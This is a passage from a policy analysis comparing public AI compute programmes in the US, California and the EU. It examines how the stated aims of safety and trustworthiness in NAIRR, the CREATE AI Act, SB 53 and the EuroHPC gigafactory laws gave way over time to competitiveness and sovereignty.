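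### From concentrated compute to biased AI

The members set out their reasoning in the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). It forms a chain:

1. Research at the frontier of AI needs a great deal of computing power and data.
2. Large companies, rich universities and national laboratories hold most of both, so other researchers cannot do this work, and some of the best leave for companies.
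3. The people who can do it come from too narrow a range of backgrounds.
4. They bring too narrow a range of ideas, and build tools that "perpetuate systemic bias".
5. The country loses talent and inventions that it needs to stay ahead of its rivals.

A shared national resource would break the chain at the second step.

The first two steps of the argument are the strongest. According to published estimates, training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters costs about $1.6 million, which is more than most university groups could spend. By 2021, the largest models had over a thousand times as many parameters.

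The third step is much weaker. Among US residents who received AI doctorates in 2020, 7 per cent were Hispanic and 2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.9 and 13.6 per cent of the population. About a fifth of AI doctorates in North America went to women. These figures don't show that a shortage of compute caused the imbalance. The Task Force itself noted that women's share had barely changed in a decade, while the cost of frontier research rose enormously. If expensive compute were the main thing keeping women out, their share would probably have fallen. The Black and Hispanic shares did fall after 2010, which fits the argument better, although schooling, money and hiring could also explain the decline.

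The Task Force cited other work for the fourth step and gave no example. The claim is plausible, since people tend to notice the faults that affect them. But a system can also learn bias from its training data, and a more varied team would still have to look for that bias and have the authority to fix it.

The fifth step concerns China. The Task Force warned that American dominance was under threat. Authors based in China had overtaken Americans in citations of AI journal articles, and Chinese patent applications far outnumbered American ones. Much of its report discusses equity, but the Task Force valued diversity partly as a way to stay ahead. A later official could therefore drop the third and fourth steps, go straight from concentrated compute to national competitiveness, and still have an argument for the same programme.

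### Four goals and a price

The Task Force wanted to "strengthen and democratize" American AI while protecting privacy and civil rights, and gave NAIRR four goals: innovation, diversity of talent, capacity and trustworthy AI. The trustworthy AI goal covered research on AI's effects on society, ways to test and audit systems, and good habits among researchers.

The plan would cost about $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the computers, data and other resources, $370 million for an organisation to run them, and $30 million for outside evaluation. The government would spend $750 million on new resources every two years, because AI hardware quickly becomes outdated. NAIRR would also need at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters, nearly six times the size of GPT-3.

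The Task Force calculated the figure from one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021, allowing for demand the agency could not meet. It concluded that about 19,000 users would have needed over $1 billion, or $53 million for every 1,000 users. It then assumed that the number of AI researchers would keep growing.

At full capacity, NAIRR would supply 140 to 180 million hours a year on four-GPU computers, or 560 to 720 million GPU-hours. That would give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each on a four-GPU computer, or it could serve 75,000 people and up to 120 teams working on problems the size of GPT-3. But at $53 million per 1,000 users, $2.25 billion would cover only about 42,000 people. The Task Force presumably expected computing to become much cheaper. That was reasonable in 2023, but it makes the budget look less certain than a six-year table suggests.

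The calculated price depends on how many people use the machines and how much they use them, so removing the fourth goal, trustworthy AI, would not change it. That goal had more influence on the plan's rules, which included an ethics board, a review of proposals and yearly training for every user.

### What the Task Force meant by safety

The Task Force used the phrase "AI safety", without defining it, in its summary and in a nearly identical sentence in its conclusion. Both times it comes last in a list of fields where NAIRR could open up opportunities, after auditing, testing and evaluation, trustworthy AI and bias mitigation. An appendix also includes safety among the properties of AI systems that researchers might study, along with robustness and interpretability (the effort to understand what happens inside a model).

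The plan discussed bias, loss of privacy and violations of civil rights at length. It mentioned misuse in passing, in a sentence that also covered AI's effects on the environment, and did not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of an advanced system. Most uses of the word "safe" in the plan refer to the "Five Safes", a set of rules for protecting confidential data. The members finished their work in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people in Washington talked about catastrophic risk.

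In its interim plan of May 2022, the NAIRR Task Force recommended that resources be "specifically allocated to support research on AI trustworthiness". The final plan, which went to Congress eight months later, leaves this out of its rules for allocating computing time, although those rules would have let the director hold back 5 to 10 per cent of the resources for emergencies and other discretionary uses. The final plan also asks the operator to report how much time goes to environmental research. Judged by reserved capacity, the case for trustworthy AI was slightly weaker in the final plan than in the interim one.

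When the plan came out, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, praised it for building "on-ramps" for communities and regions that the field had underserved. He said it would support responsible AI and ensure long-term American competitiveness.

### A safety order starts the pilot

Congress did not act on the plan, but on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Among other things, it gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot version of NAIRR. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot provide new funding, and the next president can cancel it.

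The structure of Biden's order suggests that safety was not the reason for the NAIRR pilot, although the order's title suggests it was. Biden put NAIRR in the part on innovation and competition, along with measures to attract skilled immigrants. A separate part on safety and security required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and test results. The order did not connect these requirements to the provision of public compute.

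NSF gave safety more prominence than the order required. When it launched the pilot in January 2024, it said the first projects would advance safe, secure and trustworthy AI, or apply AI to healthcare and the sustainability of the environment and infrastructure. But "trustworthy" still had a broad meaning, so a project on fairness in medical software would have fitted the theme as well as one on models that deceive their users. Safety has since ranked lower in NAIRR's stated aims.

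Federal funding for the pilot came to just over 1 per cent of the budget the Task Force had proposed, and companies contributed more than the government did. According to Government Executive (2026), they included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Donations got the pilot running quickly, but they fit awkwardly with its safety theme, because a researcher looking for faults in a company's model may depend on that company for access or computing time. Britain's compute review had raised the same worry about academic independence. The pilot has more than 25 partners, which reduces the problem because a researcher who fears offending one can apply for another's resources.

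### The first CREATE AI Act

Four senators, two from each party, had already tried to write NAIRR into law. In July 2023 Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023). They began by arguing, as the Task Force had at greater length, that very large technology companies held most of the compute and data, that this had left the research community insufficiently diverse, and that the United States needed all its talent to keep its lead.

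The bill's first purpose was to advance "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research and development. Its fourth was to support the testing and evaluation of AI systems used in the United States. This commitment was stronger than the Task Force's because it made testing a purpose of the resource, not just something users might choose to do.

The bill had broad support, but Congress did not treat it as urgent. The Senate's commerce committee approved it in July 2024, and the House science committee approved a companion bill that September. Axios (2024) described NAIRR's purpose as increasing competition and making sure people develop AI responsibly. Neither chamber passed the bill, and BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act of 2024* (2023) lists it as dead on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended.

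### January 2025: a new president keeps the pilot

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, including the instruction that had created the pilot. No law protected the pilot, but NSF kept it going.

In July, the administration set out its aims for NAIRR in its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The plan discussed NAIRR under open-source and open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Start-ups and academics depend on such models and need computing power to work with them, so the plan told agencies to obtain more resources from technology companies through the pilot and to build a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR. The argument was still about access, but the plan did not mention groups underrepresented in the field, and the word "lean" suggested a budget below $2.6 billion.

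The Action Plan called for a government programme of safety research on interpretability, on controlling AI systems and on making them harder to trick, and it named NSF as a participant. But it put this in a separate section and did not link it to NAIRR. It did not include the obvious step of reserving some of NAIRR's computing power for safety research.

In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run a NAIRR Operations Center. In the official synopsis, NSF described its aim as a partnership "to accelerate AI innovation and national competitiveness". Proposals were due in February 2026, after the pilot's original two years had ended. On 1 September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead the work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Members from both the University of California San Diego and the Texas centre had served on the Task Force that designed the role.

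In its announcement, NSF gave two main reasons for the new centre: AI-enabled scientific discovery and American leadership in science and technology. NSF said the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and thousands of "innovators and students", and that the centre would help more institutions across the country take part. The announcement did not mention safety, trustworthy AI or underrepresented groups. It repeated only the arguments about wider access and competitiveness from Panchanathan's January 2023 statement.

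The funding shrank more than the argument for it. San Diego will receive $35 million over five years, as Bruch (2026) reported for the centre. That is $7 million a year to coordinate suppliers, run a national portal, and train and support users. The Task Force had budgeted $60 million a year for an organisation with similar duties, including $10 million for the portal and technical integration alone. The new centre will mostly coordinate computing that other agencies and companies provide, so its budget doesn't measure NAIRR's total capacity. Still, this is far from a programme that would buy $750 million of new resources every two years.

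### The bill without the argument

The CREATE AI Act was reintroduced twice, and each new version included less about safety in its purposes. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2385* (2025). The four senators who introduced the original bill introduced the second, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), in April 2026.

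| | Senate, July 2023 | House, March 2025 | Senate, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purpose | Innovation, and "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research | Innovation, and the "strategic development" of AI capabilities | AI research, and research that uses AI |
| Access | Researchers and students, including groups underrepresented in science and technology | Researchers and students | Researchers and educators |
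| Testing of AI systems | One of four purposes | One of four purposes | Not a purpose, though users would still get test facilities |
| Workforce skills | Not a separate purpose | Not a separate purpose | One of two purposes |
| Safety in users' training | Required | Required | Not mentioned |

Obernolte and Beyer included strong safety provisions in the 2025 bill, even though they took "safe" out of its first purpose. NAIRR's managers would have to review applications and audit research for privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness. They would also have to give a "significant percentage" of each year's computing time to projects mainly about those subjects or about reducing risk, and favour such projects whenever demand exceeded supply.

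This is the closest any of these federal texts comes to reserving compute for safety work. But the sponsors did not define a significant percentage, and they let work on privacy, ethics and any other topic that shows a project is in the public interest count towards it, so managers could have met the target without funding any work on dangerous models. Even so, a legal duty to reserve some capacity would have been harder to ignore than the Task Force's fourth goal.

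The 2026 Senate bill contains none of this. It is much shorter and doesn't include the words "safety", "ethics" or "trustworthy". Its research security rules are meant to stop foreign governments from exploiting American research, and it bars people who work for certain foreign countries. In the terms used for Britain's programme, the senators kept protection of the facility but dropped safety research as a purpose and safety limits on users.

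The sponsors nonetheless advertised the bill as a safety measure. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026) says it would advance "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research and development. That purpose appears in the sponsors' 2023 bill but not in the new one. The most likely explanation is that someone reused an old summary. Heinrich spoke of putting safeguards in place, and Young said the country could not cede leadership to China but also had to mitigate AI's risks.

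Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supported the bill with a more specific safety case than any official had made. He said in the same release that NAIRR would provide more resources for "the alignment research needed to prevent the loss of control" over AI systems. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He added that scientists need to be able to evaluate models independently, as a matter of national security. This is a good argument for public compute, and similar to the one that British ministers used at Bletchley. The 2026 bill would allow such research but do nothing to encourage it, so alignment researchers would have to compete with everyone else for resources.

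Neither of the later bills sets a budget. The House sponsors added a power to accept donations from companies and federal agencies, and said this would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure". The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, supported the programme but objected to the lack of funding. In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), CRA pointed out that a law without new money would oblige NSF to pay for NAIRR out of its other programmes while facing large cuts. It doubted that donations could make up the difference, and asked whether the programme was worth having on those terms.

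The House bill has advanced further than the Senate one. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, after replacing the text with a version that it described as making "conforming and technical changes". It is unclear from that description whether the "significant percentage" survived. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists the committee vote as the bill's latest action as of September 2026. Despite three years of bipartisan support, NAIRR still depended on NSF's willingness to run it.

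### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration put its larger ambitions into a separate programme, the Genesis Mission. On 24 November 2025 the president ordered the Department of Energy to begin it, and compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The department owns the largest American government supercomputers and designs the country's nuclear weapons. It is to connect its computers, scientific datasets and AI models in an American Science and Security Platform, where AI agents can test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

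The order justifies this by citing a race for global dominance in AI. It also promises faster discovery, stronger national security, "energy dominance" and a better return on public research spending. The priority fields include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors.

NAIRR and Genesis both use public computers and AI to advance science, but the arguments for them differ. The Task Force started from the needs of researchers who lacked computers, and trusted them to find good problems. Under Genesis, the government chooses the problems first and then brings in the laboratories, companies and universities that can help solve them. The compute divide therefore hardly matters to the case for Genesis. NAIRR was meant to help small colleges without GPUs, while Genesis has a reason to include such a college only if it can contribute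 to work on fusion or new materials, for example.

The order emphasises security. It gives national security as a reason for the programme, and it protects the platform through user vetting, cybersecurity standards, and controls on classified and export-restricted information. Its priority fields do not include the study of how AI systems fail. This omission matters more than it would for NAIRR, because the order also requires the department to review its robotic laboratories, where AI can direct experiments. A government that plans to let AI agents run experiments in fields like biotechnology has practical reasons to find out how those agents go wrong, whether or not it cares about academic safety research.

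Like Biden's pilot, Genesis is based on an executive order, but its position is stronger because the Department of Energy already has the machines, the staff and a military mission that Congress funds every year.

### California puts compute and rules in one law

California's legislators, by contrast, combined public compute with rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. State senator Scott Wiener first tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. The bill would also have created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September because he objected to the rules for developers, which in his view singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was.

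Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53. The first version contained only the parts of his earlier bill that had attracted the least opposition, which were CalCompute and protections for AI company employees who report dangers. He added duties for developers that summer, after an expert group appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency. Fei-Fei Li, a former member of the NAIRR Task Force, co-led the group. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

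SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Under the same law, the plan for CalCompute should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", by supporting research that benefits the public and by widening access to compute.

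There are two sensible reasons to combine safety rules for frontier companies with a public computing cluster. Critics can complain that the rules will hold back innovation, and the cluster lets legislators reply that they are helping universities and start-ups while asking more of the largest companies. If the rules also require companies to disclose more about their models, outsiders need computing power to check those disclosures. Legislators probably had the first reason more in mind, since SB 53 reserves no computing time for such checks.

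The law's rules for developers also have little to do with the cluster's likely users. On the assumptions used earlier for Grok 4, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours, or 8,000 H100s running for a year. A university team is very unlikely to get that much computing time on a state cluster. California therefore put safety rules and public compute in one law without making either a condition of the other, much as Biden had done in his executive order.

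The law's duties for developers took effect in January 2026, but its CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. They call for a 14-member consortium, drawn from universities, national laboratories, labour groups, public-interest advocates and technical experts, to deliver a plan for the cluster, but not the cluster itself, by 1 January 2027. The cluster is to be placed within the University of California if possible.

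Members of Congress tried a similar combination in June 2026. According to Roll Call (2026), Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have given a permanent legal basis to both NAIRR and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The bill also contained safety provisions for frontier models and would have overridden many state AI laws, for three years according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). NAIRR could have accepted cash, services and property from companies. An AI developer could then have donated to NAIRR while being subject to safety rules under the same Act, so it would have been even more important for NAIRR to have some computing power that no developer had given it.

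## Why did the European Union write "trustworthy AI" into its supercomputing law?

Since July 2024, the European Union has required anyone who wants time on its AI supercomputers to propose AI that is "trustworthy and ethical" and in line with the Union's values. California set no such condition, and neither the British nor the US federal programme rests on a law that does. But EU lawmakers never defined "trustworthy" or "ethical", and they left the requirement out when they authorised much larger machines in January 2026.

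### Scientists' machines and a promise to start-ups

EuroHPC's 2021 governing law tasked it with building a world-leading network of supercomputers, quantum computers and data services, reducing the risk of disruption to the supply of parts, and opening the machines to more public and private users. The law made no specific provision for machines dedicated to AI, or for staff to help companies use them.

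On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, promised to let start-ups working on trustworthy AI train their models on the EU's supercomputers. Two months later the Commission launched a competition that offered AI start-ups money and supercomputing time. In January 2024 the Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the change to EuroHPC's law as part of a package for start-ups. In its announcement, reproduced by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, it linked the package to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which negotiators had agreed the month before. The Commission had therefore used the word "trustworthy" in the offer from the start, and was using it for the AI Act too.

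The Commission gave its reasons in the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)29* (EU Monitor, 2024). AI chips had become so expensive that sharing them made sense, especially for countries that could not afford a large machine of their own. To protect the budget for new supercomputers, the old law also restricted upgrades. A microprocessor shortage during the pandemic had delayed EuroHPC's machines by up to two years, so they still had plenty of life left. Adding AI chips to them would cost much less than replacing them.

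The Commission mainly argued that opening the machines would strengthen Europe's competitiveness and industrial base in AI, and that acting together would increase its technological sovereignty and help it shape global rules. The second claim resembles the British one that a country without compute cannot steer AI. The Commission did not argue that the machines would help anyone understand or control dangerous systems.

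The European Commission planned to pay for the change by moving money within EuroHPC's existing budget. It carried out no consultation or impact assessment, on the grounds that it was only amending an existing law. An assessment might have forced officials to say which projects a trustworthiness test would exclude and who would decide.

### What the 2024 law did

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, adopted Regulation 2024/1732 on 17 June 2024. It came into force on 9 July, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1732* (2024). The law created "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with AI machines, a data centre and specialists who help users.

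The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) uses the word "trustworthy" in its title, its preamble, the name of a group of activities and its access rules. It does not use the word in EuroHPC's new objective, which is to run AI factories in support of a "highly competitive and innovative AI ecosystem".

The group of activities has the grand name "AI factory pillar for trustworthy and ethical AI". The activities themselves are practical:

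- buying AI supercomputers and upgrading older ones;
- giving access to a wide range of users, including start-ups;
- running support centres and programming facilities;
- training people and working with other European AI projects.

The list doesn't include research into how AI systems fail. The closest item is help with "testing, evaluation and validation", which safety researchers would need, but so would any company checking that its product works. The law names health, climate change, robotics and automated driving as strategic areas. It adds five criteria for choosing the centres that host the machines, such as a good data connection and an experienced team, but none concerns a centre's ability to judge whether a project is trustworthy.

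The law's language about trust has practical force in only one sentence of Article 16(2a). If the Council had removed "trustworthy and ethical" from the title, the preamble and the pillar's name, EuroHPC would have bought the same machines and offered the same services. Article 16(2a) tells EuroHPC's Governing Board, which represents the Commission and the participating countries, to set special access conditions for the AI machines, including dedicated access for start-ups and other small firms. It then makes eligible only proposals for developing "trustworthy and ethical AI models, systems and applications" that fit Union values, which gives EuroHPC a legal ground for turning an applicant away.

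### How the sentence survived

The Commission wrote the sentence, and the European Parliament tried to make it clearer. Members of its industry committee tabled the 71 changes collected in the Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2024). Several found the wording loose. Susana Solís Pérez and four colleagues noted that "Union Values and ethical are general concepts" and proposed replacing both with a requirement for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Theirs was the only amendment that would have added the word "safety" to the access rule.

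Others disagreed about how much of this language the law should contain. Ville Niinistö, for the Greens, argued that the EU had made trustworthiness and ethics a condition for AI and that the whole text should reflect this. Three socialist members and a colleague wanted to add both words to EuroHPC's new objective. Robert Roos, a conservative, wanted to delete "responsible" from a phrase about "responsible innovation, whatever that may mean".

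The committee combined many of these ideas. Its version, in the European Parliament's *Rapport sur la proposition de règlement du Conseil* (2024), linked "values" to the EU's founding treaty and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. EuroHPC would write its access criteria according to "ethics by design", which means that developers address ethical requirements while building a system. Ethics reviewers from Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, would help EuroHPC do this. Parliament approved this version by 525 votes to 32 on 24 April 2024, according to its *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

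However, Parliament could only give an opinion on this law. Ministers reached agreement a month later, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU)2021/1173* (2024), and went back to the Commission's sentence almost word for word.

| Version | What a project had to be | Guidance on what that meant |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, January 2024 | Trustworthy, ethical, in line with EU values | None |
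| Solís Pérez and colleagues, February 2024 | Trustworthy, with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights | The treaty and the Charter |
| Parliament, April 2024 | Trustworthy, ethical, in line with Union rules and values | The treaty and the Charter, ethics by design, help from ethics reviewers |
| Council, June 2024 | Trustworthy, ethical, in line with Union values | None |

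None of the three institutions defined "trustworthy" or "ethical". Parliament came closest, and its treaty references would at least have specified where to find the Union's values. Its procedure might have mattered more, because it would have involved people who already review research professionally.

The Council was willing to change the Commission's draft. Like Parliament, it extended dedicated access from start-ups to small and medium-sized firms, and it made EuroHPC keep its AI machines for at least five years instead of four. Ministers therefore edited the paragraph that contains the test but chose to leave the test vague. They also left out Parliament's proposal to define the AI machines as machines for *civil* general-purpose models, so the definition does not exclude military ones.

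A vague test lets reviewers consider dangers that nobody had thought of in 2024, whereas a detailed list would have become outdated quickly. But a reviewer who has to reject a promising start-up needs a reason that will hold up if the company complains, and "not trustworthy" is hard to defend without a definition. Companies were also pressing for speed. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2024) welcomed Parliament's vote and warned that start-ups could not cope with long application procedures. The later discussion of access rules covers how EuroHPC handles the test in its calls for applications.

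### From trust to sovereignty

The AI factories spread quickly. By June 2026 they had attracted €2.6 billion of investment, and there were 19 of them in 16 countries, with 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). (JU stands for joint undertaking, EuroHPC's legal form.)

The Commission was already planning larger sites, called AI gigafactories. In February 2025 it announced an initial three to five, with 100,000 AI chips each. In April it made computing infrastructure a central part of its AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to make the EU a global leader in AI. By the end of June it had received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories, as BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025) reported. In July it proposed another change to EuroHPC's law. It argued that investing alongside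 industry would serve the public interest by strengthening Europe's computing infrastructure, on which researchers, companies and public bodies could build the next generation of AI.

The Council of the European Union adopted the change in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* on 16 January 2026. It reasoned that existing AI factories could develop mainly "middle-range" models, and that frontier models would need three to four times as many advanced chips as the best of these factories had. It also expected regions able to build frontier models to lead the world in innovation and attract the best people.

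The preambles to the two laws contain nearly the same sentence about Europe's place in the world. In the 2024 version the EU was at the forefront of responsible research and innovation "in trustworthy and ethical AI", while the 2026 version has only "responsible innovation in AI". The new group of activities is called the "AI gigafactory pillar", and one of its three tasks is ensuring "the Union's competitiveness and sovereignty as an AI continent". EuroHPC's objective now refers to a resilient AI ecosystem and to scientific and industrial leadership.

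The 2026 law keeps trustworthiness in only one place, as part of the quality of service on which bidders compete, and does not mention AI safety. It directs a new advisory group on quantum technology to consider "dual-use risks", meaning the risks of civilian technology that may also have military uses. The Council did not ask for the same advice on AI, although the law pays for frontier models.

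Competitiveness was already EuroHPC's stated objective for AI in 2024, so it did not replace safety between 2024 and 2026. Over that period, sovereignty became much more prominent and the language about trust mostly disappeared. One innocent explanation is that the AI Act had become law in the meantime, so ministers may have thought they no longer needed to deal with trust in a law about computers.

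### Who owns a gigafactory, and who may use it

The EU will have much less control over gigafactories than over AI factories, because it is paying for a much smaller part of them.

| | AI factories (2024 law) | Gigafactories (2026 law) |
|---|---|---|
| EU money | Up to half the cost of buying and of running the machine | Up to 17 per cent of the investment in computing infrastructure, at least matched by participating countries |
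| Ownership | EuroHPC | A consortium, with EuroHPC either owning a share or buying time |
| EU's share of the time | Up to half | In proportion to what it pays |
| Test of the project | Trustworthy, ethical, in line with Union values | None in the gigafactory rules |

If the EU and the participating countries each pay 17 per cent, the consortium has to fund the other two-thirds and all the running costs. The law also raised the ceiling on the EU's total contribution to EuroHPC to €4.12 billion, which has to cover ordinary supercomputers and quantum machines too.

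The access rules for the EU's share are mainly about who the users are. Users must live or be based in a member state or in another country that takes part in certain EU funding programmes. Public bodies, EU-funded research projects and small companies working on their own innovations pay nothing. The Governing Board can write special rules for strategic projects and security-related projects.

The EU may also give free computing time to European projects that build "open-frontier AI models", if they make the models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. This seems the obvious place for a public programme to impose a safety test, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies. The Council set no such test in the access rules, so any safeguards will have to come from the AI Act or from conditions that the Board adds.

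The rules on foreign control are far more detailed. The company leading a consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or firms established there. The law restricts or excludes participants from outside EuroHPC's member countries if they threaten the Union's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". A public body must approve in advance any worrying access agreement with a foreign organisation, any important change of ownership and any change in the site's strategic purpose, but it has no similar power to block the training of a worrying model.

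The law does not use the term "high-risk supplier" or name any company or country. It applies the same eligibility rules to suppliers as to participants, and requires consortia to consider supply-chain security when they choose equipment. If a supplier is a member of the consortium, extra safeguards against conflicts of interest apply. KI Bundesverband (2026) wanted EuroHPC to apply the restrictions on foreign participants strictly, and in a letter that March asked it to reject any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler, one of the giant cloud companies, had a dominant position.

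### Does the trustworthiness test apply to gigafactories?

The trustworthy AI test in Article 16(2a) probably does not apply to AI gigafactories, at least in the current procurement. The article is still in force, but it covers "AI-optimised supercomputers" and EuroHPC machines that have received AI upgrades. The Council included an AI-optimised supercomputer in its definition of an AI factory. For gigafactories, it instead used the term "AI-optimised computing capacity" and wrote separate access rules in Article 12b, which neither repeat the test nor refer to it.

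A lawyer could argue that the test does apply to gigafactories. The 2024 law defines an AI-optimised supercomputer as one meant mainly for training large general-purpose models, and a gigafactory will contain computers that fit this description. The argument would be stronger if EuroHPC owned part of the machine, because the law counts a supercomputer that EuroHPC co-owns with private partners as a EuroHPC supercomputer. It would also be stronger for an AI factory that expanded into a gigafactory, because its original machine would already be subject to the test.

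But EuroHPC will not own any part of the gigafactories it is now procuring. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU chose the law's other option, a promise to buy computing time once the sites are running. That choice removes the best argument for applying the test. Even if a court accepted the remaining arguments, it would still have to decide whether a rule about access to EuroHPC's machines also binds customers who buy time directly from a private consortium.

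The tender documents use the word "trustworthy" and come close to defining it. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) states that a gigafactory must be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI" and lists the assurances that bidders must give to this end. Data must stay within the EU's legal boundaries and comply with its data protection law. Core operations must come under the jurisdiction of the EU or a member state. Foreign organisations must not be able to interfere with the infrastructure.

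In 2024 the requirement to be trustworthy applied to projects, but by 2026 it applied to the building. The three assurances protect the user's data and the EU's control of the site, which a hospital or a defence ministry has good reason to care about. But they don't cover how a model trained there will behave, so a company could train a deceptive or dangerous system in a gigafactory that met all three.

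### The gigafactory call in late 2026

EuroHPC opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026 and wants up to seven gigafactories. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four are to be medium-sized, with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each, and three large, with at least 100,000 each. EuroHPC counts the chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful existing AI factory, has about 24,000 by the same measure.

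The target for the second phase is for the seven sites to have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents together, about a third of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In the first phase, each site needs only as many chips as Europe's most powerful AI facility has now, or about 170,000 across all seven. Even if everything goes well, Europe's plan is a modest attempt to catch up with American companies.

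Funding for the EU's AI gigafactories is less certain than the announcements suggest. EuroHPC expects more than €20 billion of the headline €30 billion to come from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU has committed only about €1 billion. Participating countries have to match it. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the post-2027 budget, which the EU has not yet adopted. Quartz (2026) reported that each large site could get up to €200 million from the EU at first and €800 million later. That leaves about €100 million for each medium-sized site in the first phase, while the Commission estimates that a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion.

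The timetable has slipped too. Bids were due on 12 November. A 5 November update to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) set the deadline for the large sites at 3 December 2026. It extended the deadline for the medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 because some countries had not finished their budget procedures. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target, which now looks optimistic for the medium-sized sites.

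Sovereignty is also proving difficult to achieve. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American chip companies. Open Future also found that the tender allows hyperscalers to be major customers, especially in the early years, and that the services they run there may fall outside the gigafactory's sovereignty rules. The commercial reason is that a consortium that has to raise billions of euros needs customers, and Europe may not yet have enough of them. But the programme could then depend on the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce.

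### Is the trust language more than a label?

The first reason to take the EU's "trustworthy AI" wording seriously is that Article 16(2a) is binding law. EuroHPC must apply it to AI factories unless the Council changes the law, whereas British ministers could promise safety at Bletchley and later stop mentioning it.

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But it mostly does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, and it exempts models built only for scientific research. The access test covers some of this work, because it applies to both academics and companies before training begins, when little is lost by refusing.

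The evidence that "trustworthy AI" is a label for industrial policy is stronger, though. The 2024 law set competitiveness as the goal and funded no safety research. Ministers turned down Parliament's help in making the test usable, then left the test out of the rules for the machines most likely to be used to train a frontier model. In the 2024 preamble, they described the computing offer as complementing the AI Act's "guardrails", which suggests they expected the Act to cover safety and EuroHPC to supply computing. EuroHPC has since treated trust similarly for AI factories. In an April 2026 call for a project to coordinate them, EuroHPC JU (2026) said the work would "promote trustworthiness and compliance".

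The Commission may have been sincere even if it used "trustworthy" as a label. The aim stated in the 2024 law's full title is to "boost European leadership in trustworthy artificial intelligence", and Parliament's committee wanted European firms to become global pioneers in it. On this view, trustworthiness was a speciality in which Europe could compete, as well as a restraint on its companies. That explains why the Commission mentioned trust so often in a law about helping start-ups. It also explains why nobody needed a precise definition, since a speciality can be useful for marketing long before anyone agrees on how to measure it.

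The public case for gigafactories still includes a promise about safety. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform states that AI developed in them "will follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics". The Governing Board could turn this promise into a requirement without a new law, because it sets the conditions for the EU's computing time. It would need support from the Commission and from 55 per cent of the participating member states, representing 65 per cent of their population. But the conditions would cover only the time that the EU pays for, which is at most about a sixth of a gigafactory's capacity.

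## What reasons did Canada, India, China and other countries give?

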